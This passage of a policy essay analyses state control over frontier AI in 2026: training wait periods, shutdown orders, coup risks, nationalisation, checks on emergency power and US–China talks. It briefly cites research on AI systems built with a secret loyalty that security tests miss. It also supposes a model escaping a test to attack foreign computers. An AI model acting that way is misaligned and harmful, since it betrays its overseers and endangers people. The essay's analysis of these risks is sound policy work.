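- **A speed limit.** A company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit and delayed training its next model from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of that minimum. A company that waits longer than its competitors puts itself at a disadvantage, which is the reason for having a law.

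The plan would cover the dangers that a recall misses, because it would give the home government authority over training and testing. It would also give that government far more power than Lutnick had in June, when the law he used covered only foreigners.

Whether the United States can safely slow down depends on China's progress. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep their pace, a 90-day halt to all American progress would use up half the lead. The proposed wait restricts only one use of a new model, so it would use up less of the lead, but it would do so again with each generation. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, through stricter export controls on chips, an end to Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation.

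Congress may take up some of this after Democrats gain control of both houses in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto any regulation that passes.

### Why it might raise the risk

Four premises support the opposite case. Each adds some risk even if the others are false:

1. One official can cut off a model without published criteria or prompt review by a court.
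2. A government that gets the strongest models first may misuse them, abroad or against its own citizens.
3. Countries that fear exclusion hurry to build their own models and take less care.
4. Defenders and safety researchers lose the tools they need.

The events of June support the first premise. Lutnick published no criteria for the controls, and no court is known to have ruled before he lifted them. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that there are "few if any constraints" on how far the state can intervene in an AI company's business. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that officials kept the government's AI testers from publishing anything during the shutdown.

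Unchecked power could lead to a catastrophe, even though an unfair decision is not one in itself. Companies that expect a shutdown whenever they report a weakness have a reason not to look for weaknesses. An official could also ignore a real danger in a favoured company's model. There is no public evidence that either has happened, and after the order Anthropic promised to report more to the government.

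The second premise is about the government itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe the most extreme misuse. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many helpers, and soldiers or officials can stop a coup by refusing to take part. The three researchers argue that AI more capable than people could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
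- A developer builds in a secret loyalty, which security tests miss, and the armed forces then adopt the system.
- A small group gets exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion or hacking, and uses them to gain power.

Home-state control most directly affects exclusive access, where a small group alone has a model's capabilities. To prevent this, the researchers recommend that developers share capabilities with several independent groups. That conflicts with the main method of preventing misuse by criminals, which is to give a dangerous model to as few people as possible. Much of the disagreement about concentration is about whether criminals or rulers are the greater danger.

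A government can also abuse AI without a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that modern democracies more often decay because elected leaders gradually extend their powers, and that digital surveillance helps them suppress opponents. Amodei's June essay gives an example from the US, where government agencies can legally buy Americans' personal data from companies and AI could analyse it on a scale that lawmakers never considered.

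The evidence from 2026 supports a modest version of the second premise. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the NSA used Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably to prepare for later attacks. This is a more powerful form of an old practice, since states spied on one another's computers long before AI. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which had tried to rule out mass surveillance of Americans, is more worrying because it punished a refusal, and a provider's ability to refuse is one obstacle to abuse.

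None of this comes close to the conditions for a coup. The government's early access lasts weeks, several companies have comparable models, and today's models cannot replace an army. The risk would grow if one developer moved far ahead of the others and only the government could use that developer's best model.

The best evidence for the third premise would be a change in China's behaviour. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that years of American chip controls pushed China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. It also presents new models from Z.ai, the city government of Rio de Janeiro and the Japanese company Sakana as responses to the June order. The order may have influenced how these developers advertised their models, but they must have trained the models before it was issued.

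The same article contains evidence against an all-out race. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying them, although they were better than the domestic chips available. China may have put long-term independence ahead of short-term speed, but whatever its reason, a country that wanted the strongest model as soon as possible would have bought the chips. Exclusion could still make China hurry, but the events of June are poor evidence that it did.

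The fourth premise is true, though the loss in June was probably small. American defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Krikorian writes that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in one release with the help of the earlier Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but developers had repaired only 97 of the flaws, about 6 per cent. Defenders could spend two weeks on the remaining repairs without a model to find more flaws.

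A longer order would do more harm to safety research. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born. Many are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover, but a ban on the rest could keep a company from using some of the people best able to fix a dangerous model.

### Nationalisation

The home state would have the most control if it took over the developers. The Cairo Review describes nationalisation as the end of a gradual process. A government first demands information about models, then requires its permission to release them, and then ties developers to its armed forces and intelligence agencies. It would consider seizing a company only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred. Four events might push Washington towards that point: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that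 regulators learned of too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a Chinese breakthrough.

American policy in June included elements of the first two steps, and politicians have raised the possibility of going further. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization", and Trump has shown interest in public ownership of shares in leading AI companies. The Cairo Review still describes formal nationalisation as unlikely in the near future.

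It reaches a similar conclusion about China for different reasons. Beijing can already direct companies through licences, state purchasing and the supply of computing power, so it has less need to own them. A takeover might also drive away the engineers and slow the work that makes the companies valuable.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several competing ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The table gives the main arguments.

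| Question | How a single project might help | How it might hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Would developers race less? | Western companies would no longer compete with one another | China might speed up in response |
| Would the weights be safer from theft? | The project would have government protection and fewer systems to defend | It would be a more tempting target |
| Would power be more concentrated? | The project could have built-in checks, such as limits on its lobbying | No competitor could expose abuses, and the government could remove the checks |

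Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. One objection is that a spy needs to break into only the worst-protected of several companies, so the security case for a single project could be stronger than Forethought thinks. The government could reduce a single project's security advantage by requiring strong security at every company.

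The events of June are another reason to doubt that government ownership would add much safety. A government that can already have a privately owned model withdrawn within hours gains little power to stop it by owning the company. The extra safety would have to come from better security and less domestic competition, and regulation can provide some of both. Foreign users would probably be worse off, since a single state project would have no rival selling them a better model.

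### Limits on the power

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government can keep this power without leaving it unchecked. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models, with emergency powers designed for AI and safeguards against control by industry. Rasser answers the concern that companies would capture such an agency by noting that in June, without one, a single company's claims led to a worldwide shutdown, and nobody is known to have verified those claims.

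The table shows how the main proposals might have changed events in June.

| Limit | Likely effect in June | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Officials would have had to show that Fable 5 crossed one | Dangerous abilities are hard to measure |
| Graded remedies | Anthropic might have fixed its classifier while Fable 5 stayed online | A mild measure may fail if the danger is real |
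| Judicial review | A judge could have demanded evidence for the order | Courts are slow, and some evidence is secret |
| Independent evaluators | Someone with no stake in the dispute could have tested Amazon's claim | They need access that a company or government may refuse |
| Shared testing with allies | Britain could have confirmed or challenged the finding | More people would know about the weakness |

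Anthropic has suggested allowing a model to be blocked only if it threatens more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to a confidential draft that Politico obtained and TechSpot described in *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). If Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding is right, the finding would have fallen far short of that threshold. A workable rule would also have to specify how likely the harm must be, because almost any capable model could conceivably contribute to an attack of that size.

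Such rules need people and methods that barely exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar proposal from OpenAI for this reason. OpenAI described in detail how federal law should override state law, but said much less about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would carry out the assessments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. Until such a law passes, the state laws give outsiders some information that does not depend on the federal government's consent.

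Graded remedies would be best when the evidence is uncertain. The government could first require a company to fix a safeguard, then limit the model to vetted users, and withdraw it completely only if both measures failed. After Anthropic declined its request in June, the government did roughly the reverse, with a full shutdown coming before the vetted list and the improved classifier.

Judicial review need not delay an emergency order. Congress could let an order take effect at once and expire after two weeks unless a judge reviewed the evidence and approved an extension. Under that rule, the June order would have needed approval by 26 June, the day Lutnick began to ease it. In his November plan, Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, but this is weaker protection than judicial review if the administration that issues the orders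 also runs the process.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can disable every check, and that test applies to all these proposals. The Commerce Department, its testing centre and the NSA all answer to the president, so giving each of them a say adds expertise but little independence. Courts, Congress, outside evaluators and allied institutes are harder for one person to control. But evaluators depend on access, and the White House's September request delayed Britain's testing. Rasser favours working towards mutual recognition, in which allies accept one another's reviews. A finding confirmed by Britain would be harder for a company or a president to misrepresent.

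### The US–China talks

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most frontier developers. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. Amodei welcomed the channel in November as a step towards further cooperation. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before Beijing treated the attack as an act of war.

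Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

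Before the autumn meetings, The Cairo Review had suggested a fuller agenda that included testing for dangerous capabilities, notice before the release of models with high cyber or biological risks, and protection of weights against theft. The public accounts of the talks don't mention any of these, or any way to check whether either side keeps its commitments. They also don't mention any promise about access for other countries, so each government remains free to cut off foreign users of its own companies' models.
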